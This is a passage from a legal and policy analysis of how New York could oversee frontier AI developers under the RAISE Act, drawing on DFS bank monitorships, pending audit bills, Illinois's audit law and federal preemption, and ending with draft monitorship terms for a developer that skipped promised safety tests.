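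The claim probably fails, because section 1428 does not require a developer to get permission. A developer may operate once it has filed the statement and paid its share of the costs. The procedure act regulates how an agency suspends a license that it has authority to suspend, and a court is unlikely to find in it a power that the legislature left out of article 44-B.

A real license strengthens a regulator's other powers too. Under *N.Y. Banking Law Section 646* (Public.Law), one of that law's licensing provisions, a licensee that defies a subpoena can lose its license. An AI developer that did the same would face a court order and possibly a misdemeanor charge, but it would keep its filing. DFS's penalties for unlicensed business also wouldn't apply to a missing RAISE Act filing. *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 408-A* (Public.Law) covers only operating without a license or registration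 required by the banking or financial services laws, and can double the penalty if consumers are harmed.

The office has some control over the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A developer that leaves questions blank therefore arguably has no valid statement on file. The office could ask, for instance, whether an outside firm has tested the developer's safeguards in the past year. But a developer that truthfully answered "no" would have completed the statement and could keep operating.

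Failing to file also carries a small reputational sanction, because the office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and customers can see who is missing. This gives developers a reason to file on time. The office therefore knows who the large developers are and can fine those that fail to file, but it does not check whether a developer is careful before listing it.

### A settlement with the office

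If a developer files a false disclosure statement and the office schedules a penalty hearing, state procedure law allows the two sides to settle, and the developer could agree to a monitor. Could the office obtain a monitor by consent when it has no power to order one?

DFS has arguably been getting monitors by agreement for years. The section of the Banking Law on the superintendent's orders doesn't mention monitors, but companies have accepted them. Federal law offers some support by analogy. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), a case about the promotion of minority firefighters, the US Supreme Court held that a consent decree could include relief that the court might have been unable to order after a trial. The agreement still had to resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case and further the purpose of the law behind it.

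An AI monitor would have trouble meeting those conditions. If the dispute were over a false list of shareholders, a monitor could check the developer's ownership records, but testing its misuse filters would be hard to connect with the case, because the list has little to do with whether a model helps people build weapons. The connection would be easier to make if the form had asked about safety testing and the developer had lied in its answer, since checking that answer would require looking at the tests. This is a good reason for the office to put such questions on the form.

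Enforcing the agreement would be harder for the office than it is for DFS in a banking case. The Banking Law let DFS penalize Paxos for breaking its written agreement, and article 44-B has no equivalent. If a developer dismissed its monitor after three months, the office might have to sue for breach of contract, and the developer could argue that the office never had authority to make the contract. The settlement could partly solve this by postponing the penalty hearing instead of ending it, so that the office could resume the case after a breach. But the office could then seek only the original penalty, which is very small.

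The table compares the largest penalties under the RAISE Act with the annual revenue of two developers, one at the $500 million threshold and one at $50 billion.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days without a disclosure statement (office) | $90,000 | 0.018% | 0.00018% |
| One first violation (attorney general) | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
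| One first and four later violations (attorney general) | $13 million | 2.6% | 0.026% |

A monitor would cost a developer far more than the office's penalty. Ocwen paid $82 million for its monitors and auditors in 2016. At $1,000 a day, the penalty would take about 225 years to reach that amount. Even if an AI monitor cost only $2 million a year, the penalty would take more than five years to match one year of fees. The developer can also stop the penalty at any time by filing a correct statement, so it would have no financial reason to choose a monitor instead.

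A developer might still agree to a monitor to reassure customers after an embarrassing incident, discourage the legislature from passing a stricter law, or keep the office from sending its file to the attorney general. But these incentives depend on events outside the office's control, and they would let the developer bargain for a monitor with a short term and a narrow remit. The office can probably accept a monitor that a developer offers, so long as the work relates to the case, but it has little chance of getting one from a developer that doesn't want it.

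### A settlement with the attorney general

The attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework or failing to report an incident, so a monitor who tested the developer's safeguards would fit into a settlement of such a case. The settlement could name the office as a recipient of the monitor's reports.

The attorney general also has powers that the office lacks. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets her investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, leaves "any rights or remedies under existing law" in place, so a developer would have a fairly weak argument that the legislature chose only money penalties. A single missed report might not count as repeated or persistent, though, so this route works best against a developer that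 has broken its promises several times.

Courts have imposed monitors at the attorney general's request on organizations that had no license to lose. In November 2022 a state judge appointed one at the Trump Organization while the attorney general's fraud case under section 63(12) was pending. But in July 2024 another judge refused to appoint one at the National Rifle Association after a trial over its misuse of funds, partly because of the cost and because a monitor could chill the group's speech.

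The possibility of an injunction matters more than the penalties. Section 1427 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Five violations would cost at most $13 million, and it would take 28 to reach the $82 million that Ocwen's monitors cost in 2016. Unlike the Banking Law's penalties, these don't grow with each day a violation continues. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $13 million in a little over two hours. A court order that kept a new model off the market for a month could cost it much more, and so could a lawsuit that forced it to hand over years of internal messages about safety. For a developer close to the $500 million threshold, $13 million is nine or ten days' revenue, so the penalty alone might persuade it to negotiate.

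New York law also gives such a settlement some force. Under section 63(15) of the Executive Law, the attorney general can accept a company's written promise to stop an illegal practice instead of suing. Breaking that promise counts as initial proof that the company violated the underlying law. The attorney general could also have a judge approve the settlement as a court order, and a developer that dismissed its monitor would then risk contempt of court. A court order would be stronger than any agreement the office could sign and, unlike DFS's consent orders, would let the developer complain to a judge if the monitor overreached.

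Sending the reports to the office would raise two smaller problems. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from New York's public records law, but it doesn't exempt a monitor's reports. The settlement would have to designate those as trade secrets or law enforcement records so that the law's general exceptions could cover them, and a newspaper could challenge that in court. The office would also need money to read the reports. It can charge all large developers for the cost of administering the act, but competitors might reasonably object to paying for work arising from one company's settlement. The simplest solution is to have the monitored developer pay the office's costs as well as the monitor's.

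The main weakness is timing, because the attorney general needs evidence of a violation before she can negotiate. At present she would have to get it from the office's files, a whistleblower or the press. A developer with a vague framework may never violate it. Her new AI unit also has other laws to enforce and, EconoTimes reports, will develop policy proposals. This route could bring in a monitor after a serious failure, as DFS did at Standard Chartered, but it can't replace the routine examinations that uncovered the problems at Coinbase and Block.

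### Pressure through banks and insurers

DFS also has leverage over AI developers because it licenses many of the banks and insurers that buy AI systems. It could tell these companies that it would scrutinize them more closely if they used models from a developer without a monitor. The developer might lose more from this than from any penalty in the RAISE Act.

The Supreme Court has limited this kind of pressure in a case about DFS, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In 2017 DFS began investigating insurance policies that the NRA endorsed, some of which broke New York law. The NRA's complaint alleged that after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the DFS superintendent, Maria Vullo, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that DFS would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters encouraging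 insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies then signed consent orders in which they agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programs, including lawful ones.

The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations described a violation of the First Amendment, but it did not decide whether they were true. Vullo could criticize the NRA and punish breaches of insurance law, but she could not threaten the companies she regulated to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy. The consent orders were part of the NRA's case, rather than a protection for DFS, because some of their terms went beyond the violations DFS had found.

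Pressure on an AI developer would not automatically break this rule, because refusing a monitor isn't an opinion and DFS has an ordinary supervisory interest in whether a bank's software is safe. It could ask every bank the same questions about every AI supplier and act on the answers. DFS would risk breaking the rule if it singled out a developer that had campaigned against the RAISE Act, or one whose chatbot gave political answers that officials disliked. An official's angry email about the company's lobbying could then be evidence that even a routine question to a bank was retaliation.

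The ruling also bears on what a monitor should do. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and a general mandate to review a model's answers would invite a challenge. A mandate limited to testing safeguards against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers the RAISE Act names, would be much easier to defend. DFS should also keep the question of a monitor separate from its dealings with banks. If it has evidence that a model is unsafe for a bank to use, it can tell the bank, whether or not the developer has agreed to a monitor.

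## Proposed New York bills, other states' audit rules and federal policy

New York legislators introduced two bills in 2026 that would establish by statute some of what the office probably couldn't establish by rule. One would make every large frontier developer hire an outside firm each year to check whether the developer follows its framework, and the other would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks. Neither would give the office examiners or let it order a monitor.

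### A yearly outside check

The Assembly's Rules Committee introduced bill A11636 on July 29, 2026, at the request of Assembly member Wright. The text, from the New York State Assembly (2026), calls the outside firm a third-party verifier. Its yearly report would cover four questions:

- whether the developer has complied with its framework, and any instances where it hasn't;
- where the framework needs more clarity and detail before anyone can judge compliance;
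- whether the redactions in the developer's published documents are lawful;
- whether the developer's statements to the public or to government about catastrophic risk, or about its own compliance, conflict with what the verifier found.

The clarity question is useful because the verifier would have to point out promises too vague to break, although the developer wouldn't have to reword them. No question covers whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that kept weak promises would still get a clean report.

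The verifier could see everything the developer has sent to the office, the unredacted versions of its published documents, and "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the assessment. That wording clearly covers documents and probably covers logs, but it may not cover running tests on a live system or interviewing staff. This gap could matter a lot, because Standard Chartered's monitor found the bank's faulty detection rules by testing them. The bill would require the office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 on the access a verifier needs for "a meaningful assessment". Those regulations could close the gap by requiring test access and private interviews.

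The developer would pay the verifier, but the payment couldn't depend on the results. Until the end of 2028, the developer could hire any firm, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. PwC could probably have met both conditions when it softened its report for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, because hoping for more work from a client is not a financial stake in that client.

From January 1, 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the office. To be accredited, a firm would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and a way to deal with conflicts of interest. The office could revoke accreditation and impose a waiting period before a verifier's employees could take jobs at a developer. These powers would give it much the same leverage over verifiers that DFS had over Deloitte, PwC and Promontory. It could also copy the code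 of conduct that DFS wrote for Deloitte and add a duty to keep every draft.

The developer would have to keep the report for five years and let the office or the attorney general inspect the full version on request. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing, and nobody would have to send the report to the office, so the office would need to request it every year.

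A report that found breaches would not oblige the developer to fix them, whereas DFS's consent orders usually required a repair plan. But the attorney general could sue over the breaches, within the RAISE Act's existing limits on penalties, and could also sue a developer that hired no verifier. The reports would give her a regular source of evidence.

### Minimum standards for frameworks

Senator Gounardes introduced the other bill on May 15, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would give the office until July 1, 2028 to adopt regulations requiring frameworks to meet minimum standards "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry practice, national and international standards and other states' laws. It would also have to consult academics, the attorney general, civil society, AI developers and the state's Empire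 AI research institute, then review the regulations every year.

The bill has no enforcement clause, and the office could write the standards but could not order anyone to follow them. The attorney general could probably enforce them under the existing law, which already allows suits against a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that fell below the minimum standards would arguably not be one. The attorney general could also sue a developer whose framework met the standards but who did not follow it.

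The word "unreasonable" leaves the office a great deal of discretion. The legislature's express instruction to set standards for a stated purpose would help the office against a challenge under *Boreali*. But the office would still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, with a small staff and a deadline about eighteen months after the RAISE Act takes effect.

The bills would work better together. Without minimum standards, a verifier may spend its time checking weak promises, and the office would have to take developers' word that they met the standards if there were no verifier. Legislators who wanted both would need to fix the numbering, since A11636 moves the office's rulemaking clause to section 1430 of the General Business Law and S10456 puts its new clause there too.

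Neither bill seems to have left its first committee. A11636 went to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee in late July, when legislators are normally out of session, and S10456 went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

A11636 would restore the annual outside audit that New York dropped while drafting the RAISE Act. The state had removed the clause by the March 2026 rewrite at the latest. It may have done so before the 2025 votes, because published summaries of a much-amended bill can include provisions from older drafts. Advocates also failed to get audits into California's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

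### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted a third-party audit requirement for AI, which New York and California had not managed to do. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same definitions as New York's law, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so the first auditors will have little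 past conduct to check.

Illinois auditors must do more than A11636 would require of a verifier. They have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, explain any material deviation from the law, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Assessing internal controls could catch a failure like Deutsche Bank's, where staff didn't follow up on an alert. The lead auditor has to sign the report.

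The Illinois law gives the state less access to the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials request the report, the law again entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain one, but no clause entitles them to it.

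Developers can also make auditors work on site and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable because stolen test results could help an attacker. But DFS built its case against PwC from old drafts and correspondence. An auditor who could take no notes would find it hard to prove, years later, that a client had pressed for a change.

The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping it, at least in the first year, when the only other risk would be bad publicity. A New York bill could avoid this by setting the minimum penalty at twice the cost of the skipped audit.

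### The auditors under the White House Accord

Developers will hire auditors before either state can require it. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On December 3 they agreed that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

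By the same day, each company will also form an internal safety team and announce how it will introduce technical controls, for instance to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. It has until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, so its auditor could start a month before the standards exist. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

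The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House did not announce a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

| | New York's A11636 | Illinois law | White House Accord |
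|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer; from 2029, only among firms the office has accredited | The developer, among competent firms without a financial interest | The company |
| Who sees the full report | The developer; the office and the attorney general on request | The developer; officials get a redacted copy | No announced duty to share it outside the company |
| What follows a bad report | Possible suit by the attorney general; no duty to repair | Possible suit by the attorney general; recommendations, but no duty to adopt them | No announced consequence |
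| When it starts | 30 days after the bill becomes law | January 2028 | Hiring by December 31, 2026 |

In all three arrangements the company picks and pays its own reviewer, whereas DFS itself chose the monitors at Coinbase and Block. A11636 comes closest to the DFS approach, because accreditation would at least let the office remove firms that were too lenient with their clients.

The Accord's auditors could still be useful to New York. If a company wrote in its framework that its Accord auditor would test each new model before release, the attorney general could sue it for skipping the test. The office could also use its rulemaking power to ask for any report the auditor delivers. Companies might respond by keeping the auditor out of their frameworks and asking for findings orally, so a reporting rule should cover oral findings too.

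### The clauses a DFS-style statute would need

The table lists the powers that DFS relied on in its consent-order cases, adapted to AI developers, and compares them with the two bills.

| Clause | What it should provide | A11636 | S10456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and records | Inspection of systems, records and staff without suspicion, wherever they are | Partly: the verifier gets materials, and the office can inspect the report | No |
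| Subpoena | Documents and sworn testimony about any duty in the law | No | No |
| Power to order a monitor | An order after written findings and a hearing | No | No |
| Revocable license | Power to refuse or suspend permission to operate, or to release a model | For verifiers only, from 2029 | No |
| Funding | Charges that pay for examiners and for staff who manage monitors | The developer pays the verifier; existing fees should cover the office's extra work | Existing fees should cover writing the standards |
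| Confidentiality | Protection from public records requests and private subpoenas, with a power to publish | Public records requests only | No |

S10456 adds little to this list, but an examiner would need the standards it calls for. An AI examiner today could check a developer only against its own promises, whereas bank examiners have a large body of law and rules to apply.

**Entry and records.** The Banking Law's examination clause is a good model, but the legislature couldn't copy it unchanged. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that punished hotel owners for refusing to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that owners must first have a chance to take the demand to a neutral decision-maker. It makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development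 is unlikely to qualify yet. An entry clause should therefore let a developer go to a judge before it faces a penalty for refusing, with a deadline of a few days to prevent stalling. The clause should also cover models used only internally.

The subpoena clause is probably the easiest to draft. The legislature could amend the Financial Services Law to say expressly that the superintendent's existing subpoena power covers investigations under article 44-B. That would end the argument over whether it already does.

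**Power to order a monitor.** DFS needed the threat of revocation mostly to get companies to consent. If the office could order a monitor after a hearing, it wouldn't need consent, and the license would matter much less. It would still need a penalty for a developer that denied the monitor access. A charge of $1,000 a day would achieve very little, but 1% of average daily revenue would be about $1.4 million a day for a developer with $50 billion a year, and about $13,700 for one with $500 million. The developer should be able to appeal to a court, which DFS's consent orders don't allow.

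A full, revocable license would be the most drastic of the six clauses. The office might hesitate to suspend it, because doing so would cut off New York customers who had done nothing wrong. A narrower power to block the release of a new model until the developer let examiners in would resemble the limit on Ocwen's growth and leave existing products available. Even this narrower power would raise a serious First Amendment question if it stopped a company from publishing a model that others could download, since courts are hostile to rules that require permission to publish.

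**Funding and confidentiality.** Once the act provided for examinations, the existing fees would rise to pay for examiners. The confidentiality clause needs more work because A11636 would exempt the verifier's report from public records requests but not from a subpoena in a private lawsuit. A developer's lawyers would worry about such a lawsuit whenever an employee wanted to tell the verifier about a fault. New York could give reports on AI developers the same protection from records requests and subpoenas that bank examination reports have.

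If legislators would accept only some of these clauses, entry and the power to order a monitor look most valuable. Entry would let the office find problems without waiting for a scandal, and a monitor could then work on the worst of them. Illinois also protects safety staff who report dangers. New York's final law left out these protections, which would help both examiners and monitors learn more.

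### Federal preemption

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court, with suggested grounds including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds most objectionable, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states, and called for a bill in Congress to override such laws.

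An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The task force doesn't appear to have sued New York over the RAISE Act, which isn't in force yet, but a suit could follow soon after January 1, 2027.

New York would have a fairly good defense at present because there is no federal statute on frontier AI safety for its law to conflict with, and the voluntary Accord doesn't change this. On interstate commerce, the state could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig housing even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. The First Amendment could cause more trouble. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. A developer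 could argue that a framework likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. The state would answer that safety test results are facts about a product and that the ruling doesn't bind courts in New York.

Congress is the larger threat, since a preemption statute could remove every AI developer from state supervision, as a federal license did for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. It would probably also end any monitorship that depended on the state law. But Congress has struggled to agree on such a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Duball reported in September 2026 that Congress was still at an impasse, that Trump continued to oppose federal AI legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

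The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released by two members of Congress, would directly affect A11636. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Federal licensing could serve the same purpose as the office's accreditation, and arguably serve it better, because one agency would see the whole industry. New York would lose something only if the final act stopped states from seeing the auditors' reports or acting on them.

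Illinois's law lets a developer comply through a federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The Accord would probably not qualify, because it sets no comparable duty to report incidents. New York's law has a similar option only for incident reports, and A11636 should add one for verification. In the meantime, the bill would not prevent a developer from using the same firm for Illinois, New York and the Accord, as long as the firm met the strictest set of conditions.

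New York has mostly gone ahead despite the executive order. Hochul approved the first version of the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and presented it as a common standard with California when the federal government had failed to act. Since then the state has brought the law closer to California's and prepared to enforce it. Matching other states is a sensible defense, because the administration's main complaint is that companies face different rules in different states. A11636 would move New York away from California on audits but closer to Illinois. A clause that let the office hold back new models would be much more exposed to a federal challenge, since no other state has one and a developer would probably delay the affected model's release nationwide.

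## What the cases share, and a monitorship drafted for an AI developer

The table compares the five main DFS settlements. The reviewer at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ was a consultant, and the others were monitors.

| Company | Trigger | Source of leverage | Who chose the reviewer | Standard applied | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered, 2012 | Investigation of disguised payments | Threat to revoke its license | DFS | Money-laundering and sanctions rules | Six years, then a consultant for one | Found faulty detection rules; illegal payments through Dubai went on until 2014 |
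| Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, 2013 | The bank's own report | Its New York license | The bank, with DFS's approval | Money-laundering and sanctions rules | Until November 2017 | Exposed filter faults at many branches; the bank left DFS supervision |
| Ocwen, 2012 and 2014 | Targeted examination | Approval of its purchases | Ocwen with DFS's approval, then DFS alone | Foreclosure law, a 2011 agreement and the monitor's benchmarks | July 2013 to April 2017, with two monitors | New leadership, but the same main computer system |
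| Deutsche Bank, 2017 | The bank's own report | Its licenses and a pending investigation | DFS | Money-laundering rules | 2017 to at least late 2020 | None published; the Federal Reserve still found faults in 2023 |
| Coinbase, 2022 | Routine examination | Its licenses and an undecided penalty | DFS | Virtual currency and money-laundering rules | April 2022 to January 2024, unless DFS extended it | Some repairs; mixed evidence afterwards |

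All five companies needed a New York license when they signed. DFS threatened to revoke only Standard Chartered's, but its other forms of pressure also came from its licensing authority. It could examine all five at any time. Two of the banks reported their own misconduct, but DFS might have found it anyway, which probably made silence less attractive.

DFS also had detailed rules to apply. Part 504, in force since 2017, covers the systems that look for suspicious payments. A company must document the detection scenarios it uses, set thresholds for them and test the whole system before and after introducing it. DFS could therefore fault Coinbase simply for having no evidence that it had validated its system. Standard Chartered's monitor had found similar failings before Part 504 existed, but only by trying to reproduce the system's results.

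The time limits varied more. Ocwen's second monitor worked from written benchmarks and left after about two years. The monitors at Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank had no written exit test with a deadline, and DFS extended both. Three cases are too few to show that a written test shortens a monitorship, but including one is an easy precaution.

### Do monitors reduce violations?

The DFS cases can't show how much monitors reduce misconduct, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without a monitor. Legal scholars wrote about monitors well before anyone measured their effect. In *The Corporate Monitor*, Khanna and Dickinson (2007) drew on interviews with monitors to examine when agencies should appoint them and what powers they should have. They noted that monitors stretch an agency's enforcement resources, and asked what duties a monitor owes to the shareholders of the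 company it reviews.

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) cites Veronica Root Martinez, another legal scholar, for the point that a monitor answers only to the agency that imposed it, and that the agency usually backs the monitor's recommendations. Most monitors' reports also stay secret or are heavily redacted. A monitor therefore has good reason to please the agency and little reason to save the company money, which was roughly Ocwen's complaint.

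Gallo and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first statistical test of whether monitors reduce later violations. They collected 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the US Justice Department dropped or postponed the prosecution of a publicly listed company. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor. The study compared how violations changed at companies with and without a monitor, before the agreement, during the monitorship and after it. Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

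Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, so the companies that got one might have differed in other ways. The researchers matched companies on their finances, governance, compliance duties and the wording of their agreements, and the result held. They also checked whether regulators left monitored companies alone, and found that environmental inspections, at least, did not fall.

The paper's estimate of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company seems to apply the percentage reduction to an average of 46 violations over the whole study period of about twenty years. At that rate, a company would commit five to seven violations in the two or three years a monitor might stay, so the monitor would prevent one or two. The direct cost was about 2% of a company's net income. Monitored companies also produced fewer patents, even after the monitor left.

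No similar study of DFS monitors seems to exist. At least fifteen have served since 2012, which is too few to distinguish a 20% fall from chance. The Justice Department results probably apply in part to DFS monitors, since eleven of the 59 monitorships were at financial companies. They are weaker evidence for AI, because a monitor's main purpose there would be to prevent a rare and very large failure, and a count of ordinary violations can't measure that. But the finding that the improvement fades is a good reason to plan a check after the monitor leaves.

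### The Justice Department's limits on cost and scope

The Justice Department has since become more cautious about monitors. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told the department's criminal prosecutors to impose one only where the benefit outweighs the cost and the burden on the business. Every agreement with a monitor must now cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job and a new estimate before each phase, and can't exceed the approved amount without written permission. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. The department has also ended some existing monitorships early, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

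Most of this would have helped Ocwen, whose order had no budget or cap. But under the memorandum, prosecutors also don't need a monitor if the company's main regulator can supervise the repairs well enough. That makes sense for a bank, which has examiners, but a frontier AI developer has none, so by the same reasoning the case for a monitor is stronger.

### Bank-style supervision of AI developers

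A monitor usually arrives after something has gone wrong. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should consider supervising AI developers continuously, as they supervise banks, because this might best reduce risks without stifling innovation. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as giving a regulator's staff the power to gather information and considerable discretion in using it.

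Others have proposed parts of this. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) said suitable rules might include licensing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. That would suit supervisors, who inspect a whole organization. A rule about released models could miss a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

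DFS's experience supports the information-gathering half of the argument. It found serious weaknesses at Coinbase and Block through routine examinations rather than in response to a scandal. The half about discretion is harder to defend. Wills accepts that supervisors sometimes work with little accountability, and DFS's consent orders limit it considerably by ruling out court review. Supervisors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect, particularly if they hope to work there later.

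They can also see a problem and not act on it. National Bank of Pakistan did poorly in six examination cycles starting in 2014 and signed an agreement to improve in 2016, but DFS did not penalize it until 2022. Levine called such a long wait for a strong response "practically unheard of".

Some in the industry prefer a different way of funding oversight. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Google adopted the idea in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version in July. Such a body could probably pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models. But it would depend on money from the companies it oversees, and the history of bank consultants shows how such dependence can soften a report.

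### A developer skips a promised assessment

Neither kind of supervisor exists yet, so a monitor would have to come from a settlement. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework that outside experts will test every new frontier model before release to check whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. In March 2027 the developer releases a model without this test because the experts need three more weeks and a competitor is about to launch. In May it does the same with a second model, and an employee tells the attorney general.

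Nobody has been hurt, and the penalty for two violations is at most $4 million. But the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, so the developer agrees to a monitor. A judge approves the settlement, and the DFS office will receive the monitor's reports. The two sides could agree on nine terms, worded roughly as follows.

**1. Selection**

> The attorney general selects the monitor through an open competition, after consulting the DFS office. The developer may object to a candidate over a conflict of interest or a security risk. The developer may not release a new frontier model until the monitor has started work.

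DFS recruited one of Deutsche Bank's monitors through an open competition in 2015. The Justice Department asks the company to nominate three to five candidates and say which it prefers. The company is then more likely to accept the monitor, but prosecutors are usually limited to people the company likes. The last sentence is there because Ocwen completed its purchases before its first monitor started work. It gives the developer a reason to help the monitor start quickly.

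**2. Conflicts of interest**

> The monitor has not worked for the developer in the past two years and will not do so for two years after the monitorship. It does not advise a competing developer in the meantime. It keeps a record of every change to its findings that the developer requests.

The two-year periods match those in the Justice Department memorandum and address a reviewer's hope of future work. The record of changes responds to PwC's deletions at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. A developer may have good reasons to ask for a correction, and the record would show those reasons too.

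**3. Access**

> The monitor may see all evaluation records, including raw results, drafts and abandoned tests, wherever the developer keeps them. It may test any frontier model that the developer has released, plans to release or uses internally. It may interview staff privately, and the developer may not punish anyone for speaking to the monitor.

The Standard Chartered case supports giving this term a broad reach, because the monitor reviewed the New York branch while illegal payments entered through Dubai. DFS's *In the Matter of Ocwen Financial Corporation, Ocwen Loan Servicing, LLC* usefully covers everything "directly or indirectly affecting New York borrowers", including matters that affected borrowers in every state. An AI settlement could cover any model or safeguard that affects New York users, even if the developer builds and tests it in California. Private interviews would prevent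 a repeat of the problem at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, where DFS alleged that the bank wanted a representative in the room.

Abandoned tests belong on the list because a developer could stop an evaluation once the early results looked bad and keep no final report.

**4. The monitor's own tests**

> Within 60 days, the monitor arranges the missing assessment of both models, with and without their safeguards. Before each later release, it repeats a sample of the developer's safety tests. The monitor chooses the sample and keeps its test questions secret.

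Standard Chartered's monitor found the faulty detection rules by running a test. An earlier review at the bank's Dubai branch shows why the monitor should choose the sample. In 2011, a compliance officer recommended reviewing 19 of the branch's business clients, according to DFS's *In the Matter of Standard Chartered Bank* (2019). The branch reviewed only five, and two of the other 14 accounted for about $100 million in illegal Iranian transactions.

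Keeping the test questions secret matters more in AI than in banking, because a developer that knew them could train its model to refuse exactly those questions without training it to refuse similar ones. Testing the model without safeguards shows how much harm it could do if a user got past the filters, and the ordinary test shows how well the filters work.

**5. Trade secrets and model weights**

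> The monitor tests models on the developer's secure systems and never receives a copy of the weights. The monitor's notes and drafts go into an archive that the developer cannot change and the attorney general can inspect.

No DFS case offers a close precedent for protecting weights. A stolen bank report may embarrass the bank or help a money launderer, but anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. The monitor doesn't need a copy of the weights, since it can learn most of what it needs by querying the model and reading the developer's records.

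The archive would preserve old drafts like those DFS used against PwC. It would keep sensitive notes secure while preventing the developer from quietly getting rid of them. The monitor should keep the most dangerous results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, in a separate file that only a few named people can open.

**6. Reports**

> The monitor reports every three months to the attorney general and the DFS office, who read each report before the developer sees it. The office replies within 30 days. Every six months it publishes the number of recommendations, the number completed and the reason for any extension.

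The order in which readers see the monitor's reports comes from a Justice Department case. Gallo and colleagues recount that under a 2005 agreement with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, senior management could review the monitor's quarterly reports only after the department had done so. The same arrangement would have made PwC's deletions much harder.

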